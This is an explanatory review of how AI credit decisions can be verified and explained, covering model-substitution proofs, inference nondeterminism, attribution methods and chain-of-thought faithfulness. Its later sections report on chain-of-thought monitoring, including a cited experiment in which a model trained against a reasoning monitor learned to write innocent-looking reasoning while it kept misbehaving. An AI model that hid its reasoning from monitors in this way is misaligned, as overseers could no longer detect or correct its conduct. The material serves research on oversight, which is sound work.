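The model version is especially hard for an outsider to check. A company that sells access to a large model could save money by quietly running a smaller one, or a compressed copy with less precise weights, and the customer might not notice from the text. A signed receipt naming the model wouldn't help much, because it is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect" (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

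*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a stronger guarantee, which comes from cryptography. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the company to the model's weights. It then expresses the model's arithmetic as a huge set of equations. With each answer, it sends a proof that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the committed weights, the input and the output. The proof must pass random challenges that a false computation would almost certainly fail. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds or seconds, without seeing the weights.

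Producing the proof is much slower. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined sold such proofs, and judged the overhead far too high for the largest models. That may be changing, since the review also lists a company, Attestable, that reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model.

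Song's own system reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. At its default setting, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, because it is designed to catch the wholesale use of a cheaper model rather than small deviations. Song's proofs also do not cover whether outside tools return correct information, so a valid proof could accompany a decision based on the wrong person's payment record.

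Even a proof that covered every step would establish only that this model, given this file, produces "declined". The applicant still wouldn't know why, because certifying the arithmetic doesn't make it easier to understand.

### Running the decision again

A complete log also lets someone rerun the decision. This requires the exact text of the application, the instructions and the policy pages, along with the bureau's original reply, because a new query might return newer data. It also requires the model's weights, the settings and details of the software and chips. If the supplier has deleted the weights, nobody can rerun the decision, even if the lender kept careful records.

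Two of the settings, temperature and seed, control randomness. The software normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. The temperature sets how much randomness there is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. The seed is the number that starts the random draws, so anyone who has it can repeat them. Even at temperature zero, a model often doesn't give the same answer to the same file every time. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws but not the small numerical differences that arise when a server runs the model.

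Those differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds. The probabilities for one applicant can therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server was. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

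*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which researchers gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but the same kind of variation could change the decision on a borderline application from approval to refusal.

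To remove it, the researchers rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the better version of their method and 26 seconds without it. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the overhead to about 34%.

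Making answers repeatable can still slow a server down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing a repeatable answer can slow every other request in its batch, and suggests that this may be why companies use the method mostly for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to fixed shapes, and reports 15% to 324% more output than with the rewritten operations. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that even when requests ran one at a time, answers could change if the server reused stored work from an earlier request. *Vosti* (2026) concludes that repeatability has to cover the whole serving system, including its scheduler and cache.

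An auditor who only wants to confirm which model ran doesn't need an exact repeat. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) rerun the text through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed. More than 98% of the tokens match, and for the rest they measure how far the provider's token was from the one the trusted copy would have picked. With 300 tokens, this identified a heavily compressed model almost every time. The method can also catch unintentional errors. The researchers mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Unlike a cryptographic proof, the check requires a copy of the weights, which companies with closed models don't share.

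If the replay works, the lender gets "declined" and the same sentence about missed payments, and knows no more about the reason than before. But the lender can now run the counterfactual test on the payment record. If identical runs sometimes disagree, the lender should run each version many times. Suppose the model declines the original application in 97 runs out of 100 and the version with a clean payment record in 95. The missed payments then made little difference, even though the letter cited them. The lender could next test a longer stay at the address. Without the log, nobody could be sure that these tests started from the same file, instructions and model as the original refusal.

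## Scores that rank the inputs to a decision

A lender that sends thousands of letters a week is more likely to use feature attribution than to rerun every application with each fact changed in turn. Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to one output. The lender then cites the inputs with the highest scores in its letter. A scorecard's points are part of the model itself, but these scores come from a separate tool that probes an opaque model from outside, and the definition of "contributed" varies between tools.

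### How the tools compute their scores

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the model in the neighbourhood of a single case. The tool makes thousands of altered copies of the application, each with some facts removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then finds the weighted sum of the facts that best matches the model's outputs, by minimising

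$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

where *z* runs over the altered copies, *f* is the model, *g* is the weighted sum, and π gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weights in the sum become the scores. Rudin's objection to imitations applies here too, although LIME needs its imitation to be right only near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may not fit even there if the model is too irregular, and suggest telling users how close the fit is.

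Gradient maps are most common for images, where researchers also call them saliency maps. A pixel's score is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes very slightly. For a loan applicant who has spent eight months at an address, the gradient would estimate the effect of one more day there. If the predicted risk stays flat until the twelfth month and then drops, the gradient is zero, even though waiting four months might bring approval. Integrated Gradients is meant to avoid this problem by adding up the gradients over small steps from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image.

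Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts in the file, and the score of fact *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all the facts, *S* is any group of them without *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output when only the facts in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in the output when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The score is therefore the average change that the fact makes, over every order in which the facts could arrive.

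Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values. They showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and a starting value, a missing fact must score zero, and if the model changes so that a fact adds at least as much as before in every combination, that fact's score must not fall. Calculating exact values requires every combination of facts, and 30 facts have more than a billion combinations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every model. Software often estimates the scores from a sample of combinations.

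### The same scores from two different rules

Suppose two lenders each use a model to estimate the risk that the applicant will default, and decline anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.30. The models treat the missed payments and the short stay at the address differently. The applicant's income stays the same.

| Problems in the file | First lender's estimate | Second lender's estimate |
|---|---|---|
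| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Missed payments only | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Short residence only | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two facts can be added in only two orders, so each fact's score is the average of two changes in risk. At the first lender, adding the missed payments raises the risk by 0.10 if they come first and by 0.40 if they come second, so their score is 0.25. Adding the short residence raises it by nothing if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, so its score is 0.15. The two scores add up to 0.40, the full rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.50.

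A letter based on these scores would give missed payments as the main reason. But the lender would have approved this applicant if either problem had been absent, because the risk would have been 0.10 without the missed payments and 0.20 without the short residence. The lender declined the application because the two problems occurred together, and the scores don't show that.

The second lender's model simply adds 0.25 for missed payments and 0.15 for a short residence, so its Shapley scores are also 0.25 and 0.15. Here a longer stay at the address would not have helped, because the risk would still have been 0.35. Two applicants could receive identical letters, and waiting a few months before applying again would help only one of them.

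LIME can give these two models different scores, depending on its settings. If it tries all four combinations and divides a copy's weight by four for each problem removed, the first lender's scores become 0.34 and 0.24, while the second lender's stay at 0.25 and 0.15. If it weights all four combinations equally, both lenders again get 0.25 and 0.15.

Shapley scores also depend on the baseline, which is the case the tool compares the applicant with. The calculation above started from someone with neither problem. A lender that specialises in people with poor credit might start from its typical customer, who has also missed payments but has lived at the same address for years. With that baseline, the missed payments would score 0 at the first lender and the short residence would score 0.30, which reverses the ranking.

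*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that scores should change with the baseline, since different baselines correspond to different questions, and that the mistake is failing to state which baseline was used. The paper cites work that applied Integrated Gradients to the same model and input with two different baselines. Changing the baseline reversed whether most features were scored as raising or lowering the output.

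Someone also has to decide how the tool fills in the facts it leaves out. It can draw them from other applicants at random, or only from applicants who resemble this one in the remaining facts. When two inputs are perfectly correlated, the resulting Shapley values can differ by any factor. The second approach stays closer to real applicants, but it can give a large score to an input the model never uses because it is correlated with one the model does use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats Shapley values as a family of definitions.

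### Explanations that name a change

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "with no missed payments you would have been approved". At the first lender, this sentence is true, and the software can easily check it by running the model on the changed application. It also shows the applicant a change that would have led to approval, which the scores of 0.25 and 0.15 did not.

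An explanation that names one change that would have reversed a decision can be true but incomplete. A rejected applicant might be told "With one fewer missed payment you would have been approved" when "With a longer stay at your address you would have been approved" is just as true. An applicant who receives only one of these sentences won't learn that either change would have been enough. Software normally looks for the smallest change, but somebody must first decide how many months at an address count as much as one missed payment. A lender could give different true explanations of the same decision by changing how it compares the sizes of these changes. Many programs also settle for a change that is close to the smallest, because finding the very smallest is hard.

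### Testing the scores

Nobody has a list of an opaque model's true reasons to check the scores against. One way to address this is to test the scoring tool on models that people can already read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. The scoring tool LIME found more than 90% of the words these models had used.

The researchers also trained a deliberately bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, so it learned to call an animal in the snow a wolf. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the parts of each photograph LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

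A map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so any map that explains the network should change. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, did not. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers were randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

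In another test, researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. An ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use a model at all, produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing isn't strong evidence for it either, because a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

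Another kind of test removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how much worse the model does. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this test is misleading without retraining. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, a network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the damaged images reached almost 64%. Most of the fall came from the original network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from the loss of information.

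"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested these scores by removing the pixels each method ranked highest and then retraining the network, five times for each setting, on three large collections of images. If a method had found the most informative pixels, removing them should have hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation hurt accuracy less. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two variants of it, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging and one that measures how much they vary, did far better than random.

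The retrained network, however, may rely on different inputs from the network whose decisions need explaining. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that if the original used one input and the retrained one does equally well with another, the test will wrongly indicate that the first did not matter. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test is biased towards blurry maps. Removing inputs without retraining can also give a misleading result. If an applicant's missed payments and short residence were each enough for a refusal, removing only one would change nothing, so the test would score it as unimportant.

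Zhou and colleagues tested scoring methods on networks whose decisions had a known cause. They gave photographs of similar-looking birds random labels, then altered every photograph that had one particular label, for example by adding a watermark. Nothing else in the pictures could predict the label, so a network with nearly perfect accuracy had to be using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. None of the five methods they tried consistently assigned the whole score to the altered area. SHAP did best, assigning an average of 69% of the total score to altered areas that covered 40% of the picture. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had also found the opposite fault, with some methods more likely than others to assign importance to features that mattered little.

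All these testers knew what they had planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to rely on a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Attribution maps could confirm that a network used the tag or stripes if the tester already suspected it and chose images that contained them. The maps were less effective for blur, and they sometimes highlighted a planted feature in networks that did not use it.

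The researchers then asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. Participants who were not warned about a possible shortcut failed to detect it with any of the three kinds of explanation. Among those who were warned, the researchers found evidence of a benefit from only one method, which looks for named concepts in a network's activations, and only when the shortcut was visible. The husky experiment may have gone better because the snow was visible and almost half the participants had thought of it beforehand. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected.

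### When the methods disagree

Most of these tests used pictures, whereas lenders mainly use tables of data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared the results of six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, when applied to the same models. One of its datasets, from Germany, contained 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. The methods disagreed more about these applicants than about defendants in the COMPAS data, perhaps because the COMPAS data had only seven facts to rank. Even with seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked them in roughly opposite orders.

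In interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they often ran into such disagreements between methods. One interviewee had seen a method count a bankruptcy towards a loan refusal while another method counted it against the refusal. In a separate online study, 86% of the responses showed people either settling disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. These disagreements give a lender some freedom to pick the explanation it prefers. People can also deliberately make attributions misleading.

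Gradients and Shapley values measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. But an applicant who reads "main reason: missed payments" can't tell which one the lender used. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Lenders would then have to choose between conflicting results less often, though methods that agree could both be wrong.

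The problem is worse for language models, because their inputs are words whose meaning depends on other words. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that scores for single words also miss the connections between them. A model that checks a claim against a document might rely on a name appearing in both, and separate scores for the two appearances would not show that the match mattered.

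*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can both be faithful to each model and stay the same after retraining. Suppose missed payments and short stays at an address nearly always occur together in the lender's data. Training could then produce a model that relies on the payments or an equally accurate one that relies on the address. If retraining replaces one with the other, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The lender can avoid this only by not ranking the two facts against each other.

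### A limit on what attribution scores can guarantee

The two lenders with identical Shapley scores are a small example of a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The result covers every method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline. Second, when a model is a sum of separate contributions from each input, each input's score depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

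Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether a slightly longer stay at the address would raise or lower this applicant's risk. Let *sensitivity* be the share of correct answers that the person can guarantee for any model in which the risk rises, and *specificity* the share for any model in which it falls. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with one half on each measure. Always answering "rises" also reaches it, with 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. So the scores can't guarantee better results than guessing.

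The proof depends on the baseline. Any model's behaviour can be changed for people who have spent twenty years at their address and left unchanged for people who have spent about eight months. The twenty-year residents form part of the baseline, so changing their results can push this applicant's score to any value, even though nothing has changed for applicants with similar stays. A positive score can therefore accompany a risk that rises, falls or stays flat. The theorem assumes only that the models are flexible enough to be altered in this way, which ordinary neural networks are.

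Because a theorem about every possible model might not matter for the models people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They found the right answers by changing one input at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but did little better than chance on images. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects small worked models in which even exact Shapley scores mislead, and adds that the approximations in the SHAP software make the problem worse.

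The theorem does not rule out reliable answers in every case. If the model is a simple weighted sum, all of these methods recover its behaviour. A plain gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change to one input. Knowing more about the model can also help, since the theorem applies only when nothing is known about the model beyond its general type.

The most useful alternative is to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs. The test would never give a false positive and would detect more than 90% of real effects, provided the output can't change too abruptly. That is a lot of runs for one letter, but answering a single question from an applicant, such as whether the missed payments changed the decision, takes far fewer.

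### Whether the decision was wrong

An applicant may want to show that the lender made a mistake, rather than learn how to be approved next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the popular methods can't show this. They judge a decision by the lender's own standard, so a refusal is wrong if the applicant's true risk, given correct facts, was below the cutoff.

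Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that a declined applicant would have been approved after nine months at their address instead of eight, and everyone agrees that one month should make no difference. Then the lender misjudged either this applicant or the hypothetical one with nine months, who perhaps should also have been declined. The explanation doesn't show which. LIME has the same weakness. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, the model is probably wrong about some similar applicant, but not necessarily about this one. Both inferences also assume that people are right about what should matter, and they often aren't. For example, a higher income doesn't always mean a safer loan, because very high incomes can go with unstable self-employment.

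The researchers recommend three other kinds of evidence, one of which is proof that a fact in the file is wrong. If the applicant can prove that they have lived at their address for eighteen months instead of eight, and the model approves the corrected application, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model.

A list of scores for a single model also cannot reveal whether equally good models disagree. Suppose the lender repeats its training procedure 100 times with different arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, and 60 of the models decline the applicant while 40 approve. If the right answer is to approve, 60 models are wrong, and if it is to decline, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random from this group therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person, assuming the facts in the file are correct.

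The third is evidence that the model has no input for, such as a letter in which the bank admits causing the missed payments. The applicant has to present this evidence to a person instead.

Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be able to run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose, so that they can find out whether a corrected fact would change the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) concludes that ready-made counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and makes a similar proposal. Both proposals would let the declined applicant, rather than the lender, decide which counterfactual to test. Neither would resolve the objection that the lender should not use the address at all, which concerns the rule rather than its accuracy.

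## Written reasoning and self-reports from language models

A lender that uses a language model can get reasons from the model's own writing as well as from attribution scores. Many models write a chain of thought before answering, and a model will usually write an explanation afterward if asked. If the company that runs the model keeps the chain of thought private, its customers may get a summary of it. For the declined applicant, these texts might read like this.

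| Text | Invented example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Two missed payments. Only eight months at the address, and the policy warns about short stays. Decline." | The model, before the decision |
| Summary of the chain of thought | "Reviewed the credit record and the applicant's circumstances against policy." | Often a different model, from the chain of thought |
| Explanation on request | "We declined the application because of two missed payments." | The model, after the decision |

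Only the chain of thought mentions the address, so someone who read just the summary and the explanation would not know it had come up.

The model takes every token of its chain of thought as input for what it writes next, so a sentence about the address can affect the decision that follows. Developers train models to use the chain of thought through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this procedure need not grade the chain of thought itself. A model may therefore write things there that its training would discourage in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. This makes the chain of thought more revealing than an answer but not necessarily accurate, because a model that answers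 correctly gets the same reward whether it wrote down everything it relied on or only part of it.

An explanation requested after a decision cannot have influenced it. The model generates the explanation from the application, its own answer and the request to explain it. It can also draw on activations stored while it processed the application and wrote its answer, so an accurate report is possible, but ordinary training does little to encourage one. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people rate highly, and raters who can't see the computation can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

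Rewarding a model for how its chain of thought looks could make that reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which OpenAI researchers rewarded a model partly for passing a check on its chain of thought. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave.

Summaries put another step between the reader and the computation. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and Anthropic's newest models return one only if the customer asks for it. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts", and OpenAI tells developers that its interface does not return the reasoning text. Anthropic and OpenAI supply an encrypted copy, which the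 customer can send back so that the model can continue its reasoning. A lender could therefore store the full chain of thought in its logs without being able to read it.

### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They set four conditions. Causal relevance requires each written step to matter to the answer. Suppose a model declines an applicant and cites "two missed payments" in its reasoning. If it would still decline the applicant after someone changed this to "no missed payments", the step was irrelevant. Causal dependence requires the decision to result from the written reasoning, not from something else that the reasoning was written to justify. Completeness requires the text to disclose every critical cause, so the chain of thought would fail if the applicant's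 postcode had also counted and the model had left it out. Soundness requires the steps to meet proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

Barez and colleagues describe the four conditions, including soundness, as jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. If a model declines someone because it wrongly treats eight months as less than six, and its chain of thought contains that mistake, the chain is a faithful account of a bad decision. Soundness is better treated as a test of the decision than of the explanation. The other conditions require the text to describe only the causes that mattered, not every calculation.

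A model's written reasoning may not match its computation, because the model does many things in parallel while its text describes one line of thought. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, it may recall the answer, use the 8 times table and carry out the division all at once, then write down only the division. Because several routes lead to the same answer, deleting a written step sometimes doesn't change the answer. Barez and colleagues also describe models that correct their mistakes without saying so. For example, a model might calculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, in the next step. In another case, a model's account of how it had added two numbers didn't match its activations. Much of the evidence for parallel routes comes from small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

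Barez and colleagues also surveyed how often researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. Of the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned the technique in their abstracts, 217 made a central claim that depended on the chain of thought being faithful. In 186 of these, the chain was part of the method, for instance when researchers read it to diagnose a model's errors. In the other 31, it supported a claim about safety or fitness for use. The share of papers that depended on faithfulness was 14 out of 35 in medicine and 3 out of 13 in law and finance, though these samples are too small to show much about either field.

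The language model GPT-4o sorted the papers into five levels based on excerpts of up to 12,000 characters, and the 217 papers are those in the top two. A person then classified 100 papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two were within one level of each other on 80. But GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the person did not. Most of these used chains of thought in their methods but did not claim that the text explained the model. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 papers in the top two levels, as its overall rate suggests, nearly half of those were doubtful. The true share of papers in these levels could be closer to an eighth than a fifth, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged there.

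### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The argument for trusting chains of thought depends on a limit in how language models compute. Nearly all of the largest models use the Transformer design, which passes numbers up through its layers once for each new token. Each layer can use results from earlier layers, for the current token and previous ones. The model can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as a token, which it then processes as input. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model must use its chain of thought as working memory for any task that needs enough sequential steps.

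In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put numbers on this limit using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes a depth of ten, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on. The researchers calculated that the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest, but the models may use much less.

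Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words in their ordinary sense because they learned from human writing. Barez and colleagues reply that models have solved some problems better after writing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The extra tokens allowed more computation but contained no information for a reader.

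METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the argument from necessity in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with a clue to each answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright. Others had to be worked out, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers also measured how often each model could work out each clue without writing out any reasoning.

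Among 21,272 runs with clues that a model could almost never work out without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient. One of METR's example chains of thought passes because it works through the clue's arithmetic correctly, even though it attributes the numbers to a dream. Under a stricter standard that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were hard.

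METR also had another language model read each problem, chain of thought and answer, without the clue, and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well when the clues were trivial, so a chain of thought can reveal that a model used a clue even when it leaves out the important step. The researchers had used an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and they worried that it had also made the models mention them more often. The results held up when the researchers prompted the models to disguise their reasoning, although they call these attempts modest.

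A monitor is a program or person that reads a model's output to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to compare monitors that read chains of thought with monitors that saw only actions and answers. The monitors that read chains of thought did much better in almost every setting, and generally better still when the models reasoned for longer. One exception was a test of whether models adjusted their answers to please the user, where the reasoning revealed little.

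The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This helped monitors, but less when they could read only the answers and not the new chains of thought. OpenAI concluded that "models are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". The experiment was preliminary and covered only OpenAI's models, but it suggests that an applicant who asks a lender's model for its reasons will learn less than someone who can read its chain of thought.

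Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for monitoring and can be part of the real computation on hard tasks. The neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both their paper and Korbak and colleagues'. The two papers mostly concern different uses of chains of thought. A monitor looking for sabotage needs only one revealing sentence, even if the rest of the text is incomplete. The declined applicant needs to know which facts affected the decision, and a chain of thought that attributes a fact to a dream would not help.

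The argument from necessity, that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, is also weaker for loan decisions than for difficult mathematics. A model can probably weigh an income, two missed payments and eight months at an address without writing anything down. If so, the reasoning in the lender's log may have had no effect on the decision. The argument would be stronger if the model had to reconstruct the applicant's cash flow from two years of bank statements.

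Training can change how monitorable a model is. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways that training can damage monitorability, including accidentally letting the grader see the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores how readable the reasoning is and how much of it the text covers, but advises developers not to train on the scores, because models might learn to raise them without becoming easier to understand. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training aimed at monitorability also made chains of thought more faithful, but does not establish how well the gains survive further training.

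### Reasoning in loops that leave no text

A looped model runs its activations, which are lists of numbers, through the same group of layers several times before it writes the next token. Each pass can build on the last, as the steps in a chain of thought do, but the intermediate results are activations, not text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had used loops in part of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn's explanation implied that a looped model's only readable text is its final answer. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that loops do not remove the chain of thought. They let a model do more computation between tokens, so it may need to write fewer of them, and making a model larger has the same effect.

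What matters is how much computation a design allows between readable tokens. Suppose a model went further than Astra and replaced its written reasoning with *N* hidden steps, each of which fed activations straight back to the first layer. For *L* layers, *T* tokens and activation lists of length *D*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the limits on opaque serial depth grow in proportion to

$$\text{written reasoning: } L(\log T + \log D) \qquad\quad \text{hidden reasoning: } N \times L(\log T + \log D)$$

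With a thousand hidden steps, the model could do about a thousand times as much sequential reasoning without writing any text. The argument that it needs to write out its reasoning would then no longer apply to most tasks.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that GPT-6 Astra's hidden depth is not much greater than that of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI nevertheless reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects monitoring to become more difficult for reasons that don't depend on design changes. Several of the experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

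### People are black boxes too

The American Arbitration Association's argument that human decision-makers are also opaque has good support in psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked. In other experiments they discuss, outsiders who only heard about the situation named much the same causes as the people who had been in it. They concluded that people often explain themselves using general theories of what influences behaviour, which can produce correct explanations but which an outsider could apply too.

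In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. In many of the other cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and one person cited earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing. This effect, known as choice blindness, shows that people can sincerely give detailed reasons that played no part in their choice.

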